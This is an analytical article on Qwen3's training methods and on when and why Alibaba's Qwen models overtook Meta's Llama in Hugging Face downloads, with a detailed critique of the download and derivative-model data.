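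Qwen3's training data doubled to 36 trillion tokens and covered 119 languages and dialects, up from 29. Much of the extra text came from Alibaba's earlier models. Qwen2.5-VL extracted text from PDFs and Qwen2.5 cleaned it up, which produced trillions of tokens. Other Qwen2.5 models wrote textbooks, questions and answers, and code. The initial training had three stages: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion with more science, programming and reasoning, then hundreds of billions from long documents.

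The main new feature was switchable reasoning. Users of earlier models had to choose between one that answered at once and one that reasoned at length first, such as DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 could do both. Alibaba trained its two largest models, the 32B and the 235B, for this in four steps:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a small set of worked solutions to hard problems. It left out problems that Qwen2.5-72B could already solve without reasoning.
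2. It used reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The 235B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 training steps.
3. It fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning. A short flag in the user's message told the model which kind to give, and reasoning was the default.
4. It used reinforcement learning again on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

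Users could also cap the amount of reasoning. When the model reached the cap, the software inserted a sentence telling it to answer from its reasoning so far. Alibaba had not trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, but found that it could. On the hard problems in AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 24.7% without reasoning and 81.5% with it.

### How Alibaba trained the small models

Alibaba skipped most of this process for the other six models and used the two large ones to train them. Each small model first trained on answers generated by a larger one, as in DeepSeek's method. The small model then generated its own answers, and training compared its predictions with the larger model's at every token.

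Both models assign a probability to each token that could come next. The KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are. For two lists of probabilities *p* and *q*, it is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens, which is zero when the lists match. Training adjusts the student to reduce this divergence.

The teacher's probabilities show the student how plausible every alternative token was, while a written answer shows only the token the teacher chose. Because the student is continuing its own text, it also learns what to do after its own mistakes, which a teacher's polished answers would rarely contain. Alibaba reports that distillation gave better results than putting a small model through all four steps, and took about a tenth of the computing time. Once it had the large models, it could therefore produce a range of small ones with much less computing time.

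Alibaba found that the 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 base models performed about as well as the 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models, respectively, so users could get the quality of the next size up on the same hardware. On MMLU-Pro, the Qwen3-8B base model scored 56.7 and the Llama 3 8B base model scored 35.4. Llama 4 had no model of that size.

For the larger sizes Alibaba did test against Llama 4. These scores are for the finished models with Qwen3's reasoning switched off.

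| Benchmark | Maverick (400B) | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Scout (109B) | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 69.8 | 62.9 | 57.2 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 15.9 | 24.7 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 37.2 | 35.3 | 29.8 | 31.3 |
| BFCL (using tools) | 52.9 | 68.0 | 45.4 | 63.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 82.7 | 96.1 | 70.5 | 92.8 |
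| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 80.9 | 75.6 | 74.1 | 70.9 |

Maverick beat Qwen3-235B on eight of the 23 benchmarks, and Scout beat Qwen3-32B on five. Llama 4 was generally better at factual knowledge, including in languages other than English, and Qwen3 at mathematics, tool use and writing. Alibaba wrote that Qwen3-32B's base model beat Scout's on all 15 benchmarks for base models, but in its own table Scout is ahead on INCLUDE, by 68.1 to 67.9.

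### The July 2025 updates

Alibaba replaced some of these models within three months. It updated the 235B and the 30B-A3B in late July and the 4B in early August. The new versions have "2507" in their names, for July 2025.

In the updates, Alibaba replaced the switchable design with two separate models in each size, an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that always reasons first. It gave up the convenience of a single model so that each version could perform better at its own task. Alibaba also doubled the amount of text the two larger models could take in, to about 262,000 tokens. The sizes and the Apache licence stayed the same.

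The split could also raise Qwen's download count, because a company that wanted both kinds of answer now had to download two models instead of one Qwen3-4B.

### The two line-ups by size

The table uses the size classes of the ATOM data. The second column gives Meta's most recent earlier model or models in each class.

| Size class | Earlier Llama | Llama 4, April 2025 | Qwen3, April 2025 | Qwen3 updates, July–August 2025 |
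|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | None | None | 0.6B | None |
| 1–5B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (September 2024) | None | 1.7B, 4B | 4B |
| 7–9B | Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | None | 8B | None |
| 10–50B | Llama 3.2 11B (September 2024) | None | 14B, 30B-A3B, 32B | 30B-A3B |
| 50–100B | Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | None | None | None |
| 100–250B | None | Scout, 109B | 235B-A22B | 235B-A22B |
| Over 250B | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Maverick, 400B | None | None |

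Meta and Alibaba both released new models in only one size class, 100B to 250B parameters. Below 100B, the newest Llama models available in the summer of 2025 were from 2024.

### Why Llama lost ground

Alibaba had several new small models while Meta had none, which may explain why Qwen passed Llama in downloads. Qwen3 also differed from Llama in quality, licence and how often Alibaba updated it, and any of these could have affected downloads.

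Llama's lead in total downloads was largest in the first quarter of 2025. Its share of new derivatives had peaked at 44% in August 2024, according to Lambert and Brand. The shift to Qwen therefore began with Qwen2.5, before the April releases, which could only speed it up or slow it down.

Llama 4 did little to slow Qwen's rise, most likely because its models were so large. Lambert and Brand estimate that a 1.5B model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400B one, so even a very good Maverick would have had limited downloads. DeepSeek-R1, the most successful model above 250B, had 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, 16 months after its release, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had six times as many.

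Releasing new small models was not enough to keep pace with Qwen, however. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, in sizes that included 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. The 1B version did well, with 36.5 million downloads by May 2026, but Lambert and Brand find that Gemma as a whole stagnated relative to Qwen. Quality is a plausible reason, since in Alibaba's tests the Gemma 3 4B base model scored 29.2 on MMLU-Pro and Qwen3-4B scored 50.6. Other plausible reasons are that Gemma had Google's own licence and that Qwen was already the usual choice for research.

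Quality also helps to explain why Llama 4 did badly even in the sizes it offered. Neither Scout nor Maverick was among the ten most downloaded models in its class by May 2026. In Scout's class, the tenth model had 3.5 million downloads and Qwen3-235B-A22B had 4.4 million. In Maverick's class, the tenth had 3.8 million, while Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had 20.6 million. A lack of small models can't explain these rankings. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines many benchmarks into one index, puts Maverick level with Qwen3-8B, which has a fiftieth of its parameters. A developer with tasks like those in the benchmarks had little reason to rent a server for Maverick. But Llama 4 could have gained only a few million downloads in these classes, or perhaps 20 million at best, which is small compared with the two families' totals.

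Qwen3-8B was a better model than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but in May 2026 it had 63 million downloads, still less than half as many as the Llama model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had come out nine months earlier, and people tend to keep a model once their software works with it. This kept Llama's old models in use, but Llama gained new users more slowly than Qwen did.

The licence looks like a weaker cause. Llama 4 kept the 700-million-user threshold and the naming and display rules, but Llama had risen to first place under much the same terms. Qwen2.5-3B also did well despite its research licence. Zuckerberg, who was not neutral, told Patel that complaints came from "open-source purists" and not from companies. He also said that Meta would have to reconsider if good alternatives made the licence a reason to avoid Llama. By the summer of 2025 there were plenty of alternatives, so the same terms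 may have hurt Meta more than before. Meta's gating of Llama on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as a cause, but it had also applied throughout Llama's rise.

The 2507 updates come closest to a test of release frequency, because the sizes and licence stayed the same. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen's growth accelerated with these updates. By May 2026, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had 44.5 million downloads, almost as many as the original Qwen3-4B (46.3 million), which came out more than three months earlier. Some of those downloads would otherwise have gone to the original, and the new version was also better, so the effects of frequency and quality can't be separated. Meta released Llama models four times in 2024 and once in 2025.

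"Little Llama" would have been new and small, with Meta's usual licence and the same training approach as Scout and Maverick. High downloads would have suggested that Llama 4's main problem was its size, while low downloads would have suggested that it was quality or the licence.

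## August to October 2025: when Qwen passed Llama, and with which models

By the end of August 2025, Qwen models had 325.4 million cumulative downloads and Llama models had 323.7 million, according to Lambert and Brand. That lead of 1.7 million, or about 0.5%, is small enough that ordinary choices about cleaning the data could move the date Qwen passed Llama by weeks. Six months later the lead was 466 million, which no plausible correction would remove.

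### What the ATOM data count

The ATOM data began as evidence for The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that went public on 4 August 2025. The campaign calls for several US laboratories, each with more than 10,000 of the best AI chips, to train open models. The campaigners had a reason to stress China's lead, although the download counts come from Hugging Face.

Outsiders can check part of the work. The list of tracked models is public, and Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a dashboard that has shown daily totals since August 2026. But outsiders can't easily recalculate the totals from before July 2025, because Hugging Face shared its older records privately.

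Lambert and Brand try to track every prominent open-weight language model released since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A model must take in and write text, though it may also accept images. They leave out image generators, as well as embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Alibaba publishes embedding models under the Qwen name, so if anything this rule lowers Qwen's total.

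Counts that include more models give very different results. *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) compares its totals with a chart from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI. OpenAI comes first in CAISI's chart because the chart includes GPT-2, a model from 2019. Most of Google's downloads in such counts are of models that analyse text or images rather than generate text. Hugging Face's own totals differ from both CAISI's and Lambert and Brand's.

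The rules have also changed. In October 2025 Lambert and Brand said that they excluded quantized versions, including those in FP8, a format that uses one byte per parameter, but their 2026 lists of popular models include two with "FP8" in their names. The number of tracked models also grew, from 1,152 at the start of 2026, according to Interconnects, to about 1,500 by the spring. The difference between totals from two editions of the ATOM data can therefore be misleading.

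The series joins two sources:

| Period | Source | Spikes removed? | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to 10 July 2025 | Hugging Face's records | Yes | Meta, Alibaba (Qwen), Mistral, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft |
| 11 to 31 July 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| August 2025 onwards | Daily readings of the public all-time figures | No | All |

Lambert and Brand removed spikes from the older records using a test based on the interquartile range, the width of the band that contains the middle half of the values. Suppose the middle half of a model's daily download counts falls between 100,000 and 140,000, giving an interquartile range of 40,000. With their multiple of 2.5, the usual form of the test adds 100,000 (2.5 × 40,000) to the top of the band and treats any day above 240,000 as an outlier. They don't say whether they deleted such days or replaced them with a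 more typical number.

This filter affected Qwen in particular. Lambert and Brand mention that Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the most downloaded models of all time, had spikes of more than 10 million downloads. One such spike is about six times Qwen's margin over Llama at the end of August. If they had left the spikes in, Qwen would probably have passed Llama earlier. But they did not filter the August data, so a burst of automated traffic that month would have counted in full.

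A smaller uncertainty is how Lambert and Brand counted downloads in the last three weeks of July. They probably used figures from the program that takes the daily readings, which was already running by then, but they only describe adding monthly increases "from August 2025 onward". Qwen and Llama together must have had around 40 million downloads in those three weeks, judging by their average rates that spring and summer.

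They also don't say whether the totals include downloads from before November 2023. They call November 2023 to March 2026 their "study period", which suggests that the count starts at zero. Leaving out the earlier months would lower Llama's total more than Qwen's, because Llama 2 was already available then and was far more popular than Alibaba's early models. The ATOM Project puts the Llama 2 family at about 60 million downloads and an early Qwen generation, with twice as many models, at 10 million. If Llama 2 had 10 million downloads by November 2023 and the totals leave them out, Llama was still 8 million ahead at the end of August 2025.

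These figures cover only Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand note that people also get open-weight models elsewhere, such as from ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba. Cloud companies also keep their own copies. Counting ModelScope would presumably favor Qwen, while counting use of the copies in US clouds might favor Llama.

### The date of the crossing

Lambert and Brand date the crossing to "September 2025". Their monthly labels refer to the first of the month, so "Aug 25" covers downloads up to 31 July, and the September totals go up to 31 August. Read this way, Qwen was already ahead when September began.

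Other sources that appear to give later dates don't really disagree. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, but their chart uses the ATOM data, so they repeat the label rather than independently confirm the date. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) has Qwen ahead "by October 2025", which would also be true if Qwen had passed Llama earlier.

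Firstpost relayed Bloomberg figures from autumn 2025 of about 385.3 million downloads for Qwen and 346.2 million for Llama. If these also come from the ATOM data, Llama had gained 22.5 million downloads since Qwen passed it. That is about a month's worth at Llama's average rate over the following half-year, so the figures probably date from around 1 October. Qwen's lead had meanwhile grown by 37.4 million, or roughly 1.2 million a day.

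At that rate, Qwen would have gained a lead of 1.7 million in a day or two, which puts the crossing in the last days of August. Adding 10 million downloads to Llama's total would delay the crossing by about eight days at the same rate, to early September. Adding one 10-million spike to Qwen's total would move it about eight days earlier, or more if Qwen was gaining more slowly in August than in September. Given these uncertainties, the evidence can only date the crossing to late summer 2025.

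### The six months after the crossing

The lead soon stopped depending on such details. This table gives the totals in millions.

| | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2026 | Increase | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 325.4 | 942.1 | 616.7 | 102.8 |
| Llama | 323.7 | 476.0 | 152.3 | 25.4 |
| Qwen's lead | 1.7 | 466.1 | 464.4 | 77.4 |

Llama's total downloads grew 47% in the six months after Qwen passed it, even though Meta released no new Llama models in that time. Its monthly downloads may not have fallen. Llama had at most 177 million downloads at the end of February 2025, so it gained at least 147 million by the end of August, or at least 24.5 million a month. It gained 25.4 million a month over the next six months.

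Qwen's growth changed much more. Qwen had at most 97 million downloads at the end of February 2025 and 325.4 million six months later, so it gained at least 228 million and at most the full 325.4 million in that time. That is an average of 38 to 54 million a month before it passed Llama. Afterwards it averaged 103 million a month, nearly double even the higher estimate.

Some of this acceleration may come from the switch to unfiltered counts in the summer of 2025. The average also includes an unusually high final month, February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5 and Qwen had 153.6 million downloads. Without that month, the average is still about 93 million a month. Even if all of Llama's downloads were genuine, about half of Qwen's 942.1 million would have to be spurious for the whole lead to be an error.

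### China passes the United States

Chinese models as a group passed US models at about the same time, probably a few weeks earlier. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered, which is a little arbitrary in borderline cases. They count Hugging Face's small SmolLM models as European, for example, while The ATOM Project lists them as American.

| Cumulative downloads (millions) | 28 February 2025 | 28 February 2026 | Growth |
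|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 | 1,150 | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 | 723 | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 | 163 | 2.5 times |

Lambert and Brand write that China took the lead in late July 2025, and that it was 23 million downloads ahead "at August 2025". Their labelling rule dates the second figure to 31 July, which makes the two statements hard to reconcile. The United States had been 80 million ahead at the end of February, so China would have gained 103 million in five months, or about 0.7 million a day. At that rate, a lead of 23 million takes about five weeks to build, so China would have taken the lead in late June. To do so in the last ten days of July, it would have had to gain more than 2 million a day.

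The change of method could explain the jump, because the new readings included spikes and covered developers who were missing from Hugging Face's older records. The figure of 23 million may also be for the end of August, which would mean Lambert and Brand departed from their rule. If they did the same for Qwen and Llama, the totals of 325.4 and 323.7 million would be for 30 September. Their rule is explicit and they say it applies throughout, so the totals are more likely to be for 31 August, but Qwen may have passed Llama in September.

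When the ATOM Project campaign started on 4 August, it counted around 300 million downloads each for American and Chinese models and predicted that China would "soon take the lead in all-time adoption". Those totals covered only the six developers in Hugging Face's older records.

There is some independent support for a change around this time. Meinhardt and colleagues, citing *Economies of Open Intelligence*, report that Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and US developers 15.8%. These percentages cover every kind of model and a single year, not a running total. Like the ATOM data, they show that China had moved slightly ahead.

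If China passed the United States in tracked downloads before Qwen passed Llama, Chinese models other than Qwen must have had more downloads at that point than US models other than Llama. Most of those Chinese downloads were probably of DeepSeek's models, which had 128.2 million downloads by the start of 2026.

By the end of February 2026, this had reversed. Chinese models other than Qwen had about 208 million downloads, while US models other than Llama had 247 million. OpenAI had released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. By mid-October they were getting 5.6 million and 3.2 million downloads a month, according to Lambert and Brand. China's overall lead now came entirely from Qwen, which had 82% of all Chinese downloads.

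### Small models

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The 7–9B class has 33.8%, and the 1–5B class has nearly as much.

They also list the ten most downloaded models in each size class, as of late March 2026 and 23 May. The March lists are closer to when Qwen passed Llama, but still date from almost seven months afterward. Four of the 25 Qwen models on them came out after August 2025, though these four total only 33 million downloads. The counts also change quickly. Qwen3-8B went from 42.5 million downloads on the March list to 63 million on the May list.

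The March lists seem to use higher counts than the main series. The 17 Llama models on the lists total 508.7 million downloads, while the series has 476.0 million for all Llama models combined at the end of February. Llama was gaining only about 25 million downloads a month, too few to explain the difference. The lists most likely use Hugging Face's all-time figures with the spikes left in. This might also explain why Lambert and Brand put the total for all tracked models at "over 3 billion" in one place and 2.04 billion in another.

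The table shows total downloads, in millions, of the Qwen and Llama models on the March lists. It excludes models that other developers made from them.

| Size class | Most downloaded model | Qwen models in top ten | Their downloads | Llama models in top ten | Their downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B (72.8) | 5 | 146.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (150.6) | 6 | 380.3 | 3 | 141.9 |
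| 7–9B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (133) | 3 | 202.7 | 5 | 266.1 |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b (54) | 4 | 89.6 | 2 | 32.8 |
| 50–100B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (20.2) | 3 | 25.7 | 5 | 44.2 |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b (29.2) | 3 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 250B | Llama 3.1 405B (20.3) | 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 23.7 |
| All classes | | 25 | 856.2 | 17 | 508.7 |

Qwen has the most popular model in only two of the seven classes. US models lead the other five, and three of those leaders are Llama models from 2024. Qwen is ahead overall because it has many popular models and because the classes where it does best are the ones with the most downloads.

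Below 5B parameters, the Qwen models on the lists have 526.7 million downloads and the Llama models have 141.9 million. Above 5B, Llama is slightly ahead, with 366.8 million to Qwen's 329.5 million. Qwen's entire lead on these lists comes from models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

The lists probably understate Qwen's position among larger models, because they stop at tenth place. In the 7–9B class, the tenth model has 26.7 million downloads, so a Qwen model with 20 million would not appear. Alibaba has released far more models than Meta, and its less popular ones could together put Qwen ahead among models above 5B too, but they would be unlikely to change the basic pattern.

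Lambert and Brand write that the largest models are the only class in which Qwen lacks a significant lead, but their own lists cast doubt on this. Among the top models in the 50–100B class, Llama has well over 1.5 times as many downloads as Qwen. In the 100–250B class, gpt-oss-120b has three times as many downloads as the three Qwen models combined.

DeepSeek leads among models above 250B parameters, with 47% of tracked downloads. Its two versions of R1 and two of V3 had 40.9 million downloads in total by late March. The only Qwen model in the top ten for this size class was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, then about a month old, with 2.1 million. Interconnects had noted at the start of 2026 that the four DeepSeek models were far ahead of any large Qwen model.

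But so few people download models of this size that DeepSeek's success hardly affects the overall totals. The ten most popular models above 250B have 78.8 million downloads combined, about half as many as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct alone.

Automated tests, which often use very small models, are the main reason to be wary of Qwen's download total. The most suspect models are the five listed Qwen models under 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which together have 297 million downloads. Without them, Qwen's total at the end of February 2026 would be 645 million, still 169 million more than Llama's.

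This test is biased against Qwen because it excludes every download of those six models, including the genuine ones, and removes nothing from Llama, whose 1B models must also have attracted some test traffic. The March counts are also a few weeks newer than the total, and probably include spikes that the series leaves out. Qwen's lead in early 2026 therefore doesn't depend on its tiniest models, although its lead in August 2025 did, because removing almost any one of its popular small models would have put Llama back in front.

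### Qwen2.5 or Qwen3?

At the end of August 2025, Qwen2.5 had been out for eleven months and Qwen3 for four. Based on the figures, Qwen2.5 appears to have done more than Qwen3 to help Qwen pass Llama, although many reports credit Qwen3, the newest generation at the time.

The best evidence from before Qwen passed Llama is The ATOM Project's comparison of model generations. Llama 2 had been about 50 million downloads ahead of an early Qwen generation. By the summer of 2025, Qwen2.5, not counting Qwen3, was only 20 million behind the Llama 3 models, including versions 3.1 and 3.2. Both generations had passed 120 million downloads.

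*Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025), which uses a different dataset, reports that people downloaded small Qwen2.5 models more than 750 million times in 2025, compared with more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. It counts each model's downloads only for the first year after release. If that limit applies to these totals, the count for Qwen2.5 stops in September 2025, just after Qwen passed Llama, and the count for Llama 3.1 stops in July.

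These numbers are much higher than those in the ATOM data, where Lambert and Brand counted only 325.4 million downloads for all Qwen models from 2023 to the end of August. The filter may account for some of the difference, because Qwen2.5-1.5B was among the models with very large spikes. Praas and colleagues' ranking is more useful than their totals. They warn that their data include repeat downloads, some of which may have been made to raise a model's count. They also describe the Qwen2.5 models as starting at 0.6B, a size that exists only in Qwen3, so they may have mixed in some Qwen3 downloads.

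Qwen2.5 also leads in the lists from late March 2026, where its models have 577.4 million downloads, or 67% of Qwen's total on the lists. The Qwen3 models have 236.0 million, or 28%, and most of the rest belongs to Qwen2. Qwen3's share was almost certainly smaller in August 2025, when it had been out for four months rather than eleven.

This also rules out the claim, which spread in late 2025, that Qwen3 had over 600 million downloads by mid-December (Çelebi, 2025, *Alibaba’s Qwen3 surpasses Llama as top open-source model*). The listed Qwen3 models had fewer than half that many three months later. The figure probably covers the whole Qwen family, for which Xinhua reported 700 million downloads in January 2026.

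Qwen3 affected when Qwen passed Llama. Its 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B models had been available for four months when Qwen moved 1.7 million downloads ahead. Lambert and Brand find that a typical top-ten model in the 1–5B class gets 722,000 downloads in its first 30 days, so these four together must have passed 1.7 million long before the end of August. Without Qwen3, Llama would still have been ahead at that point, unless most of the people who downloaded Qwen3 had chosen Qwen2.5 instead. Qwen2.5 would probably have overtaken Llama anyway, but later.

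Qwen3 became more important after Qwen passed Llama, again mainly through its small models. In December 2025, its five most popular models had more downloads than all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), Moonshot AI and MiniMax combined, according to Interconnects. The five were the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B models and the July update of the 4B Instruct model.

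Lambert and Brand repeated the comparison for February 2026 with six Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 8B, including their quantized versions. These had 32.9 million downloads that month, against 32.8 million for everything from the same six companies. The six models accounted for about a fifth of Qwen's downloads, and the rest came from Qwen2.5, other Qwen3 models and the new Qwen3.5.

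## What other measures of use show

The totals that put Qwen ahead of Llama all come from Hugging Face's download counter, which usually goes up when a program requests a model's settings file. Other researchers have removed repeat downloads from those counts or measured something else, such as what people build from the models, how much text they process with them, and which models appear in scientific papers. Nearly all of these measures put Qwen ahead of Llama, but the size of its lead varies, and two of them put DeepSeek ahead of Qwen.

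### One download per user per day

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and eight co-authors, four of them at Hugging Face, uses the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts each user at most once per model per day. It also excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which make up more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads.

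Under this rule, the firm whose test server loads a 0.5B model 100 times a day adds 30 downloads in thirty days instead of 3,000. The company that downloads a 70B model once and serves 5,000 customers still adds one. The rule therefore makes the distortion a hundred times smaller but doesn't remove it.

A second filter deals with old models that programs keep loading after people have lost interest. vLLM's automated tests, for example, download OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses. The researchers therefore count a model's downloads only in the first year after its creation. These are their leading groups for August 2024 to August 2025:

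| Country or group | Share of downloads | Uploader | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no known organisation | 33.8% | lmstudio-community | 16.4% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% | DeepSeek | 9.6% |
| China | 17.1% | comfy | 5.4% |
| United States | 15.8% | Qwen | 4.6% |

China's lead over the United States in downloads is only 1.3 percentage points, and 57.6% of downloads are not attributed to any country. Many of the downloads are of image generators and embedding models. Models that generate text accounted for only about a fifth of downloads among the most popular models in 2025.

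Meta is not among the top ten uploaders, and the tenth had 2.2%, so Qwen's account had more than twice the share of any Meta account. This is a poor comparison of Qwen and Llama, however, because the ranking includes only models created from August 2024 onwards. It leaves out Llama 3.1, which came out in July and includes Meta's most popular model, but counts all of Qwen2.5, which came out in September.

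The comparison with DeepSeek is fairer because the period studied covers both R1 and Qwen2.5. DeepSeek has twice Qwen's share in this data, but in the ATOM data Qwen had about five times as many downloads as DeepSeek at the start of 2026.

### Why DeepSeek comes out ahead of Qwen

Removing repeat downloads lowers the counts of small models the most, because programs reload them most often. DeepSeek-R1, which is far too large for routine software tests, was the most downloaded model of the year on this measure, with 2.8% of all downloads. Many separate people evidently downloaded it, even if only out of curiosity. The one-year limit also puts Qwen at a disadvantage, because its ATOM total includes models from as far back as 2023.

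When someone downloads a repackaged copy of Qwen, the download counts toward the account that uploaded the copy, not Alibaba's. One such account, lmstudio-community, uploads versions of Qwen and other developers' models for LM Studio, an app for running models on a home computer. It had over three times as many downloads as Alibaba's Qwen account.

DeepSeek's account is 5.0 points ahead of Qwen's. Qwen would match it if Qwen's share of LM Studio's downloads were about 30 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's. That is possible, since Qwen has many models that fit on a home computer, but DeepSeek's small distilled models fit too.

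A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* sets out another rule for giving credit. The researchers trace the downloaded model to its parent, then to that model's parent, and so on until they reach a model with no known parent, whose developer gets the credit. If a model lists several parents, they follow the first. If the downloaded model lists none, its uploader keeps the credit.

Under this rule, a download of DeepSeek's distilled 32B Qwen model would count for Alibaba if the records list Qwen2.5-32B as its parent. The ranking in the table instead credits the uploader. Even where the researchers apply the rule, it can't fully correct for copies, because they traced the lineage of only 2,875 popular models. Their chart that uses the rule still shows the lmstudio-community account as a major developer, which suggests that many of its copies have no recorded parent.

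They also tried changing the one-year limit. With no limit, old embedding models dominate the later years. With a six-month limit, the overall trends are the same but sharper. This supports their general picture of the site, but doesn't show whether Qwen or Llama would rank higher under a different limit.

### The same project with repeats left in

The project also has a public dashboard that uses Hugging Face's ordinary counts, which include repeat downloads. Comparing those counts with the cleaned data gives a rough idea of how much repeat downloads affect the totals.

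The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2% of downloads of popular new models and the United States 27.9%. It presents these as results from the paper, but they must include repeats, because China's downloads alone come to 2.7 billion and the entire cleaned dataset has only 2.2 billion. China has 1.6 times as many downloads as the United States when repeats are counted and 1.1 times as many when they are removed.

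The combined share of individuals and online groups falls from 57.6% to 21.1% when repeat downloads are counted. This is probably because programs download a company's official repository repeatedly, while a person downloads a repackaged copy once and keeps it. The two sets of figures may cover slightly different models and dates, so repeat downloads may not explain the whole difference.

The AI World count by Praas and colleagues comes from this dashboard. In its 2025 totals, Qwen2.5 leads Llama 3.1 and 3.2 by roughly 1.5 to 1. Praas and colleagues name Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama as the most downloaded recent families, and note that large models such as R1 do much better when each user is counted only once.

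Both versions have the same one-year limit, so repeat downloads are probably a large part of why Qwen beats DeepSeek in the ATOM data. It is less clear that repeat downloads explain Qwen's lead over Llama, which also has popular small models. In the cleaned data, a repackaged Llama 3.2 1B had 1.0% of the year's downloads and a similar copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 0.9%.

### Models built on Qwen and Llama

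The main problem with download counts is that a single test server can add thousands of downloads by loading Qwen repeatedly. Counting derivative models avoids this problem because a test server doesn't upload new versions of Qwen.

Lambert and Brand calculate each model family's share of the new derivatives uploaded each month. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's was 25% in November 2023, peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Mistral's share was 57% in December 2023 and then fell by even more than Llama's.

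Most of this change happened before Qwen passed Llama in total downloads. From May 2025 on, Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives every month, while Llama and Google's Gemma each had about 10%. Llama's share held up fairly well given how few models Meta released. The 69% figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month.

Few new derivatives are based on DeepSeek's models. Chinese models together accounted for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, and all Chinese developers other than Alibaba combined made up only about one percentage point of that. DeepSeek's R1 is too large for most people to fine-tune, so this measure is also biased towards small models. But it is better evidence of use than a download, which may only be a server checking that a model loads, because anyone who fine-tunes a 1.5B model is using it.

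#### Spam and the June 2024 figure

Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became "the primary choice as a base model as early as June 2024", but they also say that month's outlier is mostly spam that their filter missed. The date therefore deserves little weight, especially as Llama's share peaked two months later.

Spam can inflate any derivative count, since one person can upload thousands of nearly identical models. Lambert and Brand count only models with more than five downloads, but that threshold is easy to reach. The tags they use also depend on uploaders naming the right parent model.

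Raw totals are even more open to distortion. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that by mid-2025 more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Over 200,000 repositories mentioned Qwen in their tags. But Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that the Qwen model with the most derivatives is Qwen1.5-0.5B, a tiny model from early 2024 that isn't among the ten most downloaded models under 1B parameters. The June 2024 spam may explain this, and in any case the 113,000 derivatives can't all be serious projects.

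#### The US government's count

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, also counted derivatives in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. It had no obvious reason to flatter Chinese developers. NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes the commerce secretary as saying "American AI dominates".

CAISI found that people had shared more modified versions of Qwen than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's models combined, according to a news story carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes what seems to be the same finding, but applies it to Chinese models in general.

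Hugging Face's own comparison shows a smaller lead. Alibaba ranks first among companies, with almost as many derivatives as Google and Meta combined. The counts may cover different dates, and some may leave out older models such as Google's BERT. Qwen was ahead of Llama in each count.

The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford figure that 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 were built on Chinese base models. This may not be independent support, because the Stanford brief used the ATOM data for its download chart and probably for this figure too.

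CAISI's download count is the only measure that had Meta ahead of Alibaba. According to the MEXC story, OpenAI was first and Alibaba was still closing in on Meta for second place at about the time Qwen passed Llama in the ATOM data. CAISI's chart includes models as old as GPT-2, so if it also counted models like OPT-125M for Meta, its result covers Meta's whole history on the site, not Llama alone.

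### Tokens on OpenRouter

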